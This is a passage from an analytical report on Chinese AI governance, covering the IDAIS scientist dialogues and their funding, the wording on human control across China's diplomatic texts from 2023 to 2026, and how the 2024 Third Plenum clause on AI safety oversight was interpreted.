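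In London, Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell and others turned to misuse by criminals and terrorists. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese announcement about preventing AI-driven attacks on society. The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. This is close to the ability that the Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit.

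The signatories' proposals were more practical than the earlier ones. They called on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delay before release, and to write this into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also proposed giving verified defenders early access to new models so that they could fix weaknesses first. To prevent biological attacks, they wanted countries to require companies that make DNA and other genetic material to screen orders. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

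They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead, using the term *shikong* (失控) in the Chinese text. The 2023 statement had said that AI systems might "completely break away from human control" (完全脱离人类的控制).

### Who paid

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the dialogues. It started as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and states that it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Much of its known funding comes from American philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 specifically for IDAIS.

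Signatories led the Chinese partner institutions. Huang chaired BAAI, Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. American foundations helped to finance the dialogues, while state-backed laboratories hosted them in China. Neither side seems to have seen this as an obstacle.

### What reached officials

Xue Lan had the clearest official role of any signatory, as chair of the science ministry's committee. Fu Ying knew how the foreign ministry works from her experience as a diplomat, but she had left government. Zeng Yi joined an AI advisory body, but it reported to the United Nations. Yao's influence comes mainly from his reputation. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, are the scientists with the best-documented access to China's leaders, but neither is among the signatories that the organisers list for the first three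 meetings.

The organisers described two meetings with Chinese officials. In Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and chief executives on the second day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Shanghai the scientists also presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives. The organisers named no officials and had an interest in reporting success, but it is plausible that the meetings took place. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* carried a press report that interpreted the officials' presence in Beijing as a sign of "tacit official endorsement".

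One meeting appears in an official record. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reported that Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, met Hinton and other experts on 24 July 2025, during the IDAIS meeting. Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development and encouraged the experts to work together through WAIC. The city presented them as guests of the conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened two days later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The report is firm evidence that the experts had access to a very senior official, but weaker evidence that Chen discussed deception by AI systems or read the scientists' statement.

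Beyond these meetings, any influence of the dialogues on official documents can only be inferred from timing, and the dates do not always support that inference. China's foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which demands human control, on 20 October 2023, eleven days before the first IDAIS statement. The human-control wording was already in the 2021 Norms. If scientists supplied it, they did so through Xue's committee rather than the dialogues.

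The Beijing red lines came four months before the Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, and six months before TC260 named several of the same dangers in its Framework. This order is at least consistent with influence. Sheehan described a similar sequence, with the Party and government issuing stronger statements as elite scientists warned of the risks, and added that Chinese academics have more say in policy than their American peers. But there were other possible influences in the same months. Zhipu signed safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin advised an international scientific report on AI safety that was released there. Neither Sheehan nor the organisers identified an official who changed a text because of IDAIS.

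Borrowed wording can be hard to trace, as with the phrase "public good". The English text of the first IDAIS statement called AI safety "a global public good", but the Chinese text called it "a common interest of the whole world" (全球的共同利益). In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers published a report on AI safety as global public goods, and two months later the Venice signatories used the standard Chinese term (全球公共产品). But the scientists and advisers meant research that makes AI safe, while Xi applied the phrase to the technology itself in April 2025.

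### Did officials allow the warnings first?

The influence may also have run the other way, with scientists beginning to speak about extreme risk because the leadership had already made the subject acceptable. According to Logogram, careful people in China generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and prominent figures sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would hardly have hosted foreign scientists for talks on human extinction if senior officials had objected.

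Officials had also used similar language before the first dialogue. Three months earlier, in July 2023, Zeng warned the Security Council about extinction. At the same briefing, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button.

Permission explains the content of the warnings less well. Huang wrote about machines surpassing people in 2015, Yao raised safety from about 2020, and Gao's paper appeared months before the Norms. At WAIC in 2024 the scientists disagreed openly about how close AGI was, which would be odd if officials had told them what to say. Signing a letter to pause AI experiments also fitted poorly with a national plan to lead the world in AI.

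Logogram also doubted that the warnings were mainly propaganda for foreigners, since many of the speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not publicized abroad. It suggested that some experts might want to be seen as far-sighted, especially those who had taken up the subject recently and said little of substance. But it argued that scholars have considerable freedom to say what they think when the leadership has not yet settled on a position. By this account, official tolerance made it easier for scientists to speak in public and meet foreign colleagues after 2023, but their arguments were largely their own.

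## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the diplomatic texts after it

Xi Jinping made human control of AI part of China's official position abroad in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The call for human control takes up part of one of the initiative's eleven clauses. Much of the rest concerns who may develop AI, on what terms, and who writes the rules. Over the next three years China signed or issued a series of international texts on AI, and most of them gave far more space to development and access than to danger. Several of them left out the wording on human control, which returned in 2026.

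### Where Xi announced it

Xi gave the speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. His audience included heads of state and government and the heads of international organisations. He mentioned the Initiative in a passage on scientific cooperation, according to *China to advance sci-tech innovation to support high-quality Belt and Road cooperation* (2023), a report by CGTN, China's international state broadcaster. In the same passage he promised to raise the number of joint laboratories with partner countries to 100 within five years. Few of the governments represented had a company that could build a frontier model, so access to AI was a more immediate concern for them than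 losing control of it.

China's foreign ministry explained the Initiative the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The spokesperson tied it to Xi's Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives, three earlier programmes that set out his view of world order. The "core components" the spokesperson listed included equal rights, opposition to exclusive groups, testing by risk level, a possible UN institution and help for developing countries, but not human control.

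China also took the Initiative to the United Nations. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang Jun (2023), the ambassador who had compared AI to a runaway horse that July, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. He listed it under five agenda items. One was on the biological weapons convention, although the Initiative never mentions biological weapons. He may have had in mind its clause on terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

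### The clause on human control

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens by warning of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and describes AI governance as bearing on the future of humanity. It does not list the risks. The closest it comes to a method for dealing with them is its fifth clause, which calls for a system of tests and assessments "based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management", meaning that regulators would treat AI systems differently according to their type and how dangerous they are. The Initiative does not define the levels or describe what would put a system in the highest one.

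Under the same clause, "R&D entities" (研发主体), the organisations that develop AI, should make it more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of their data, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". They should also build technology that others can review, monitor and trace.

The Chinese text of the Initiative uses the same wording as the 2021 Ethical Norms, character for character, in its demand for human control. The phrase followed a list of users' rights in 2021, but the 2023 Initiative placed it among technical duties for developers. This is closer to how AI safety researchers discuss control, since a model that its makers cannot explain or predict is also hard for them to control.

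This is a modest step towards the idea of losing control to advanced AI. The drafters did not mention artificial general intelligence, systems that resist correction, or any duty to be able to shut a model down. A manufacturer of industrial robots could read the clause as a call for good quality control. The phrase gained weight mainly because Xi had now endorsed it.

### Sovereignty, equal rights and the United Nations

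Other clauses are more specific about whose conduct the drafters objected to. The second clause requires those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". This could cover a foreign chatbot that criticised the Communist Party, so the clause extends to diplomacy the concern about political content that drove China's domestic rules. The Chinese version goes slightly further than the English, requiring suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of the other country's laws.

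The fourth clause gives every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, an equal right to develop and use AI. It encourages open-source sharing and opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The drafters named no country, but the day before Xi's speech the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese text twice calls such obstruction malicious (恶意), a word the translators left out both times.

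In the last clause, China calls for developing countries to have more say and supports discussions, within the United Nations framework, on an international institution to govern AI. China had good reasons to prefer the United Nations. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries. China does not belong to the Group of Seven, which was writing its own AI principles that autumn.

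The remaining clauses cover privacy, discrimination, ethics reviews, military AI, consensus among countries and the use of AI to manage AI's own risks. None of them obliges a government or company to do anything. Still, officials soon used the text to guide standards work in China. At TC260's meetings of 1 to 4 November 2023, Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed that the committee use the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 later named the Initiative as the basis of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

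### China at Bletchley

In the same week, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a Chinese delegation to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government's list of participants also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, had opposed inviting China.

On 1 November the governments present published the Bletchley Declaration. *Safe AI in the City of Lights* (2024), by Trivium China, a research firm that tracks Chinese policy, lists 28 countries among the signatories, including China. The signatories singled out frontier AI and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They traced the danger partly to deliberate misuse and partly to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were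 especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

This wording was much more specific than the Initiative, which does not identify a class of dangerous systems or a way control might fail. But the British hosts led the drafting, so the wording is better evidence of what Beijing would accept than of what it would have written.

Signing the declaration placed no new requirements on China. The signatories agreed mainly to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and meet again. They accepted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which did not require China to change its rules. The declaration also mentions help for developing countries, and Wu repeated the Initiative's claim in his speech at the summit that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI.

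Staying away would probably have been worse for China. The United States, Britain and their allies would have discussed the rules for frontier AI without it, two weeks after Xi had objected to exclusive groups. The worry about exclusion looked reasonable on the second day, when a smaller number of governments and leading companies agreed to test new models before release and China did not take part. China therefore had a reason to sign whether or not its officials were sincerely concerned about the risks.

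### The joint statement with France and the talks in Geneva

Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint statement on AI during Xi's state visit to France in May 2024. They recognised the technology's "potential and actual risks" and promised effective measures against them, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). They also supported safe and reliable systems, cooperation through the United Nations, and stronger cyber defences for developing countries. The Chinese text calls for protecting personal data, users, and people whose works AI systems use. Neither the passage on risks nor Xinhua's summary mentions human control, catastrophic harm or frontier models, which makes the language much vaguer than that of the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

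Digital Watch, a Geneva-based observatory of digital policy, reported in *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* that Zeng Yi took part in drafting the statement. Zeng had warned the Security Council about human extinction the previous year. If the account is right, this is a rare documented case of a scientist from the extreme-risk debate helping to write a Chinese diplomatic text. Zeng praised the agreement for covering ethics, safety and security "at a fundamental level", but it was milder than his own public statements, perhaps because two governments with different priorities had to accept every line.

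The subject had largely faded from the two leaders' joint texts by December 2025. The *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* on global governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) recalls the 2024 agreement in its preamble but does not mention AI in any of the five points that follow.

On 14 May 2024, a week after Xi left Paris, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit in California the previous November. Each government published its own account instead of a joint text, so there is no agreed wording on risk. The White House reported that its officials had stressed safe and trustworthy systems and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its officials had protested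 against American restrictions on China's AI industry and supported the United Nations as the main channel for governance. The two governments did not hold regular meetings afterwards, though they agreed on a new AI dialogue in September 2026.

### The Shanghai Declaration

China had more control over the wording at its own conference. In July 2024, WAIC published a declaration, available in English from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office as the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). It uses "we" without identifying the group and lists no signatories.

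The section on developing AI comes first and is the longest, with seven paragraphs on subjects such as industry, data and professional training. The five paragraphs on safety cover "data security and privacy protection" first, then hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. The declaration calls for tests based on risk levels, as the Initiative did, but does not call for AI to remain under human control.

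The declaration comes closest to addressing loss of control in its promise to use AI tools to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". This keeps people in charge of the tools that regulators use to manage AI, which is narrower than keeping people in charge of AI in general. The declaration also uses "controllability", which is as ambiguous here as in the Party's standing formula. Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen spoke urgently about safety at the same conference, but the declaration does not reflect that urgency.

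### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

The most specific commitment to human control came from Xi and Biden's last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which was close to a phrase in the Initiative about major countries.

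The nuclear wording resembles that of the 2021 Norms but probably came from elsewhere. The United States, Britain and France had publicly committed to human control over nuclear decisions in 2022, and in May 2024 the American arms control official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. Beijing thus accepted a formula that Western nuclear powers already used.

The commitment is more specific than anything in the Initiative because it identifies a decision that people must not hand over to a machine. But the leaders did not address AI that analyses radar warnings or recommends targets, so a person who makes the final decision could still be acting on a machine's mistake. They also set up no means of checking compliance. The fear behind the statement was that governments would give a computer too much authority, which could happen with a simple program, rather than loss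 of control in the sense of a system that escapes correction.

### Paris and the Action Plan of 2025

RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States declined to sign, as did Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit. The signatories wanted AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe. Britain said the statement did not adequately address national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who represented China, offered to help safeguard security and share the achievements of AI.

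The longest of these texts is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), released at the WAIC in July 2025. Only the tenth of its thirteen points is mainly about safety. Several others cover industry, computing infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. The introduction calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", close to Xi's wording at the Politburo session that April, and warns of "unprecedented risks" without naming any.

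The safety point has more practical detail than the Initiative. It calls for countries to share information about safety risks, develop emergency responses, invest in safety research and trace how people use AI services. Another point proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. But the text refers only generally to "safety and controllability" and does not call for human control, and the danger it names most clearly is misuse.

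A day earlier, in the same city, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had ended their meeting with a statement whose Chinese title called for human control. The omission shows that officials did not insist on the phrase in every international text, but not that they rejected the scientists' statement, since they must have finished most of the drafting before then.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

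Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international body at the 2025 conference. Li warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Indian magazine saw the plan as an attempt to challenge American influence over AI rules, while CGTN (2026) described it as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the digital divide.

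Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards. SESEC, a European standards project, noted in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that most members were from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership and governance.

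*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation's task as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It does not mention loss of control, frontier models or safety tests. An organisation with these members could spread Chinese technical standards and training, but few of the members develop the systems that worried the Bletchley signatories.

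### The phrase returns in 2026

Xi opened the 2026 WAIC the day after the signing. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In his closing remarks he called for constant improvements to measures that "forestall loss of control". The sentence is about precise and effective oversight, so he could have meant either that operators lose control of AI systems or that the technology develops faster than regulators can respond.

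He demanded human control and, in the next sentence of the same paragraph, opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls. The Initiative had put the same two messages in neighbouring clauses.

The conference's closing text was more precise. A chair's statement is the host's summary of a meeting, and other participants do not have to endorse every line, so Chinese officials had considerable freedom over its content. Jiemian's version, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), brings back the Initiative's wording on human control. It warns that frontier AI threatens critical infrastructure such as finance and electricity, and asks leading AI companies to develop models "with prudence" and fit them with guardrails. It also calls for clear limits on what AI agents, which carry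 out tasks with little human intervention, may decide and do.

This text is closer to the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risk than any other whose wording Chinese officials controlled. Its appeal to "global leading AI enterprises" applied first to American companies, which made the strongest models at the time, so it placed relatively little burden on Chinese industry.

| Text | Closest wording to human control | Compared with the Initiative |
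|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | "always remains under human control" | |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | Sharper, with frontier models and misaligned systems named |
| China–France statement, May 2024 | None in Xinhua's summary | Vaguer |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No joint text | No comparison possible |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | "human decision-making and supervision" | Vaguer, and limited to AI used for governance |
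| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Sharper but confined to one decision |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | "controllability" | Vaguer on control, more detailed on emergency response |
| WAIC chair's statement, July 2026 | "always remains under human control" | Sharper, with frontier models and agents added |

### What stayed constant

Human control therefore appeared repeatedly but not consistently. The texts that Beijing shaped most freely are the best test, because no foreign partner could have removed the phrase, and the drafters left it out in both 2024 and 2025. Its return in 2026 followed rapid progress in AI agents and cyberattack tools, which is consistent with growing concern. It also coincided with Xi's presence, and drafters may have matched the text to his speech. The Initiative remained in circulation throughout, and UNCTAD's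 *Contribution by China* (2025) records that China submitted it again to a United Nations panel on science and technology in November 2025.

The more stable part of the message is that developing countries should have access to AI and a say in its rules. In a 2026 speech, Xi listed what China had done since the Initiative, including a UN resolution on building AI capacity, an action plan on the same subject, a programme for international cooperation on AI applications, and the new organisation. All are mainly about development. He then offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised to help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. The state planning agency and other departments issued an action plan that day covering eight areas of cooperation, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to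 step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xi made no comparable offer in the speech on keeping advanced AI under control, such as joint testing of frontier models or money for safety research.

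## The Third Plenum decision of 2024 and later statements by Party leaders

In July 2024 China's leaders addressed AI safety in the decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a document written mainly for their own officials. The twelve-character clause on AI safety calls for oversight without naming a danger, and Party publications explained it in different ways over the following weeks. Xi and other Party leaders have since said more about how officials should manage AI risk, but little about which risks they mean.

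### What a Third Plenum decision does

A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, and each committee's third plenum has usually dealt with economic reform. The Third Plenum of 1978 began the "reform and opening up" that brought markets back to China. The 2024 meeting, held from 15 to 18 July, adopted a 50-page decision. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a guide for ChinaTalk readers, Bit Wise put the number of reform measures at 300 and called the decision aspirational because it sets priorities without specific targets. The Central Committee wants officials to complete the reforms by 2029, according to Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee adopts resolution on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024).

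Officials have to act on the decision, although it creates no penalties for companies. The CPC Central Committee told them in the last item to assign each reform to a department and define that department's responsibilities, and it promised inspections of the major reforms. A short clause can therefore give an agency a mandate to write a rule, as the Party's 2020 outline did for recommendation algorithms. The AI clause names no department, so each of the bodies competing to write AI policy had reason to claim responsibility for it.

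### Three translations of one clause

The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature translated the clause as a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) used "AI security supervision system".

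The Chinese phrase (建立人工智能安全监管制度) has no equivalent of "to ensure", and *anquan* could mean either safety or security. The official translators chose "safety", while Bloomberg's wording would have made readers think of hackers or foreign powers. "Oversight" is also narrower than *jianguan* (监管), which covers regulation by binding rules as well as supervision.

Chinese officials commonly use the term *anquan jianguan* (安全监管) for the inspection of mines and factories. Sheehan told Colville that the decision and some of the explanatory documents tended to group AI safety with large-scale industrial safety, or to use terms that had previously referred to major industrial accidents. This supports translating *anquan* as "safety" rather than "security", although factory safety has little to do with preventing AI systems from resisting correction.

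### The clause's place in the decision

The Third Plenum decision calls for oversight of AI safety in the last sentence of item 51, on public security, in the part on national security. The same sentence calls for a stronger cybersecurity system. The item begins with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety and biosecurity.

Sheehan inferred from this order that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. He was confident they did not mean politically sensitive chatbot answers, because the Central Committee had dealt with generative AI in a separate passage. According to Bit Wise, that passage was in the section on cyberspace and public opinion.

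This is the best-supported reading, since it rests on the text that the Central Committee approved. It explains why AI appears beside epidemics and why the leaders dealt with generative AI under a separate heading. But it identifies only the scale of the harm, not its cause, which could be a faulty system in a power grid, a terrorist who gets help from a model, or an AI that escapes its operators. The clause is also in the same sentence as cybersecurity, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of attacks on networks.

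Sheehan first called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" of concern about AI safety among top leaders, in a social media comment that Bit Wise quoted. By late August, after official commentaries had appeared, he described a mixed picture.

### How Party publications explained it

According to Sheehan, an official explainer published with the decision referred to AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". On this reading, AI safety covers the technology's effects on society in general. This reading fits the harms most visible to officials in 2024, but it does not explain why the Central Committee would put job losses in the same item as disaster relief. The explainer's list of risks also closely resembles the warnings in the State Council's 2017 AI plan. The drafters may have reused a standard list, in which case the omission of frontier risk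 reveals little about the leaders' views in 2024.

A follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Sheehan reported that it stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". A focus on large models would explain why the leaders acted when they did, a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. However, Sheehan described the piece as an op-ed, which has much less authority than the decision. The usual Chinese word for "frontier" (*qianyan*, 前沿) also means "cutting-edge", so "frontier safety technology" may mean advanced safety techniques for any kind of AI.

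Publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments produced a study guide for officials, which CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* translates in part. The guide warns against repeating the mistake of "development first, governance later" and against growth at the expense of safety. It says that AI, as a disruptive technology, may carry risks that are hard to foresee, and calls on officials to assess each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes or blind spots and deal with them promptly.

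The compilers also argued that China needed the same oversight system to take part in and lead the global governance of AI. They pointed to American safety standards, European rules and Britain's AI summit, and criticised the technology barriers that Beijing calls "small yards with high fences". The British summit, held at Bletchley Park, was about frontier AI, so they evidently knew of the debate over its risks. But they listed the summit with Europe's much broader rules and did not describe how humans might lose control of AI. They ended by asking that AI "always" develop in a direction that helps human civilisation, and did not repeat Xi's phrase about human control.

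The leaders endorsed at least some of this explanatory material. Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top seven leaders, co-edited official study materials on the decision, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Their being named as editors probably indicates that they approved the materials more than that they wrote them.

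Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, was the official most likely to implement the clause, and he put development first. He discussed the clause with Xinhua on 12 August 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. He planned to strengthen China's own large models and computing power, guide their use in different sectors, and maintain a safety "bottom line" by developing standards. Standards are quick to write and easy to revise, but not all bind companies.

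In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the oversight system both a necessary response to AI risk and a first step that would remove institutional constraints and release new economic growth. Their article shows that a scholar could support the clause without fearing a loss of control over AI.

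The evidence suggests that the leaders wanted officials to treat AI as a possible source of large public emergencies. That includes frontier risk, but the leaders could have approved the clause without believing in that risk.

### Davos, emergency planning and the Politburo

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to MIRI, he warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss rules through the United Nations, so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box". Blaming rivalry between states was convenient for a government facing American export controls, but many AI safety researchers make the same argument, since companies and countries in a race have less time for testing.

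Domestic emergency planning also began to cover AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported in early 2025 that high-level government plans for public safety and emergencies referred to AI safety, and that national plans for technical standards explicitly mentioned frontier risks. The emergency plans support reading the plenum clause as a public-safety measure. They are weaker evidence of concern about loss of control, because an AI emergency could also mean a hospital's computer system failing.

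Xi chaired the Politburo's second study session on AI that April, where he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the Chinese government had not used the latter phrase about AI before. Concordia AI also considered his call for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document to date.

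The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a recent speech by Xi as a sign that experts in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes founded that year, might be influencing the leadership. Some of those experts appear worried about catastrophic risk. But the mechanisms Xi proposed have a closer source in the plenum decision, which called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biosafety and for better emergency response to disasters. Xi may have extended to AI the methods that officials already used for epidemics and floods. Zheng Nanning, who lectured on the day of the speech, worked on subjects such as advanced computing architectures and had rarely discussed large models in public, according to Concordia AI.

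### The five-year plan and the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025 the CPC Central Committee (2025) published its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The legislature approved the plan's full outline the following March. In the proposals, the Committee called for using AI throughout the economy, public services and culture, and for better laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines to govern it.

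The proposals also list AI among the emerging fields, such as data, biology, nuclear technology and outer space, in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities. This gives AI a high rank among security concerns, but the list mixes hazards with fields of international rivalry. An official could therefore respond by testing models for dangerous abilities or by protecting Chinese companies from foreign sanctions.

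On 28 October the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it came into force in 2017. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarised a new Article 20 on AI, under which the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and "safety/security oversight". The last item put wording very close to that of the plenum clause into law.

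Article 20 assigns tasks to the state, so on its own it does not require companies to test their models or keep them under human control. It may still give ministries the basis in higher law that they need to issue rules on AI risk, although its broad language does not settle what those rules may require.

A dedicated AI law would settle more, but *AI Policy in China* describes a speech in which a senior legislative official suggested relying on existing regulations and local trials for now. Two years after the plenum, work on a law was still at the research stage. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

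### Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026

At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2026, Xi asked for close attention to the "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks of AI, the Straits Times reported. Intrinsic risks come from the technology itself, and derivative risks come from its use and its effects on society. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework uses similar categories. These categories cover almost any AI risk, so the remark does not show how much weight Xi gave to loss of control.

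Xi's call to "forestall loss of control" is more specific but ambiguous. In July, MIRI introduced the quotation by writing that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". In an October update, MIRI kept the quotation but wrote only that he "warned", which is more accurate.

In Shanghai in 2026, Xi largely repeated the remedies he had listed at the 2025 Politburo session but changed the goal. He had asked officials in 2025 to make AI safe, reliable and controllable, and now asked countries to keep it under human control. The change fits a pattern in his statements since 2018.

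| Occasion | Main audience | Xi's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session, 2018 | Chinese officials | "Secure, reliable, and controllable" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Foreign governments | "Always remains under human control" |
| Meeting with Biden, November 2024 | The American government | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Chinese officials | "Safety, reliability, and controllability" |
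| WAIC, July 2026 | Foreign leaders, officials and companies | "Always under human control" |

On these occasions, Xi spoke of human control to foreigners and of controllable technology to his own officials. This supports analysts who see the language of human control as diplomatic positioning, though five occasions are too few to prove that he chooses his words by audience. But the phrase originated in a domestic document, the Ethical Norms of 2021, and what Xi says abroad also guides officials at home. For example, TC260 based its Framework on the Initiative.

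Other leaders have been more specific about foreign threats. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A major cyberattack is a frontier risk, but Chen was worried about American models attacking Chinese systems, not about AI escaping its developers' control.

### The weight of development

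Bit Wise found four mentions of AI in the plenum decision. The Central Committee listed AI among strategic industries that deserve better policies, promised to improve the "developing and managing" of generative AI, and included AI in cooperation with Belt and Road countries. The fourth is the safety clause, so safety is fairly prominent by this count alone.

The drafters gave far more space to technology as a whole. The Central Committee devoted a full section to "new quality productive forces", its term for growth based on advanced technology, and made detailed promises on research funding, tax relief and talent. In a separate explanation of the decision, Xi complained that China still relied too heavily on key technologies controlled by others. The drafters also called for *zizhu kekong* supply chains, free of foreign dependence, in fields such as chips, machine tools and software. The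 official translators used "self-supporting and risk-controllable" for the phrase.

State bodies later kept the same order of priorities. The State Council issued its "AI+" opinions in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and society. In a January 2026 report on safety governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology described development as a "flywheel" in which innovation and use drive each other, and wrote that industry needed to embed a safety "kernel" in it. In this metaphor, safety is part of development and does not slow it.

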